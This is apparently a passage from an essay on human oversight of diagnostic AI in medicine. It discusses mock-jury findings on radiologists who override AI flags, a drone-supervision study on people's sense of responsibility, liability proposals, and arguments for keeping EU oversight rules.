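A doctor who overrides an AI program and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that choice in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in *NEJM AI*, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, that tested how mock jurors in the United States respond. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers varied whether the AI had agreed with the radiologist or flagged the condition.

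When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both figures were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim doesn't give the percentages for when it agreed, so it's unclear how much the AI's disagreement added. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate.

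Some of this extra blame may be reasonable, because a correct flag is evidence that the abnormality was visible, and it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors judge her decision already knowing that the flag was right. In the screening example, only about 4% of the program's flags were right, so a radiologist who dismissed a flag after a careful look would nearly always have been correct. A patient who sues her will be one of the exceptions, and jurors who don't know about the false alarms may think she ignored a reliable warning.

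The resulting incentive is stronger when the AI flags an image than when it clears one. If a radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary test, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer. If she rejects a correct flag, she may face a jury that has seen the AI's warning. Bernstein worries that doctors will order extra scans to protect themselves. When the AI clears an image, a radiologist who suspects disease takes little legal risk by ordering another test. But if she agrees with the all-clear and both are wrong, jurors are likely to be more lenient than if the AI had contradicted her, so she has less legal reason to keep searching.

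These cases were simulated, and in a real trial jurors would hear expert witnesses from both sides. Bettelheim notes that courts have set few precedents for AI and malpractice. The research measured jurors' verdicts, not doctors' behaviour, so the effect on diagnosis is an inference. Fear of being sued could still influence doctors if they believe juries think this way.

The person overseeing an AI system also sees responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, participants saw six possible actions, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one available, depending on their group. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

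People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more, and felt that they had less influence on the crash and less knowledge of the situation. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six actions. Participants could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. In the first nine situations, the group with one action made the best decisions, because the AI had left them only the correct action.

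The participants were neither doctors nor trained drone operators, and the experiment measured only how responsible they felt. A radiologist can usually write her own diagnosis, so she has more freedom than someone with a single button. But a hospital can limit that freedom, for instance by leaving no time for a second look or by requiring a written justification for each override. If Faas and colleagues' result applies to radiologists, she would then feel less responsible for the diagnosis, but the mock-jury research suggests that a court might still hold her responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that people in such roles can become scapegoats.

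Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, a doctor who lacks one of these through no fault of her own is not morally responsible for an AI error she fails to catch, even if she is legally liable for it. Much of the responsibility would lie with whoever set up her work.

Changing the liability rules could reduce or increase the pressure on doctors to defer to AI, depending on the change. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure could help a doctor defend a reasonable override, since jurors were more lenient when they knew the error rate. A shield that protected doctors only when they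 followed the AI would increase the pressure to defer by making agreement even safer. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of blame, but doctors need time to do this.

### The case for keeping oversight rules

Sterz and colleagues review criticisms of oversight rules. One is that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, yet the law appoints those same experts to supervise them. Some critics cite evidence that people supervise AI poorly and demand proof that oversight works before the law relies on it. Without that proof, they argue, a doctor's signature may only make a flawed system look acceptable.

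Sterz and colleagues reply that poor results under bad conditions are not a reason to abandon oversight. People have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and researchers are learning what helps them do it. The rules also benefit patients in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. A named doctor can explain the diagnosis, reconsider it if the patient mentions information the program didn't have, and use her authority to reject the program's answer. Without such a person, a wrong diagnosis may go straight to the patient.

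A doctor who catches few errors can still be better than no check at all, as long as she overturns very few right answers, like the deferential doctor in the table. Doctors can also oversee the program as a whole. A radiologist who misses a single wrong answer may still notice that the program has started flagging nearly every scan from a new machine, and Article 14 requires that she be able to stop it. A sudden change like this is probably easier to spot than one missed tumour among hundreds of healthy scans, but if the program starts to miss more cancers and nothing else about it changes, doctors could take a long time to notice.

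The law may also treat a decision as automated even when a person signs it. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a ruling on credit scoring by the EU's Court of Justice under data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions. The court looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even if a person could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organization could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The ruling concerned loans, but a patient could make a similar argument against a hospital whose doctors sign whatever the program displays.

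The argument that some check is better than none fails if a program becomes so accurate that doctors overturn more right answers than wrong ones, and the errors they correct are no more serious than those they introduce. Reviewing every case would then harm patients overall. A hospital could instead have doctors audit the program by reviewing a sample of its cases without seeing its answers, and give them the authority to suspend the program. A person would still be responsible for the program, but no doctor would look at most patients' scans.
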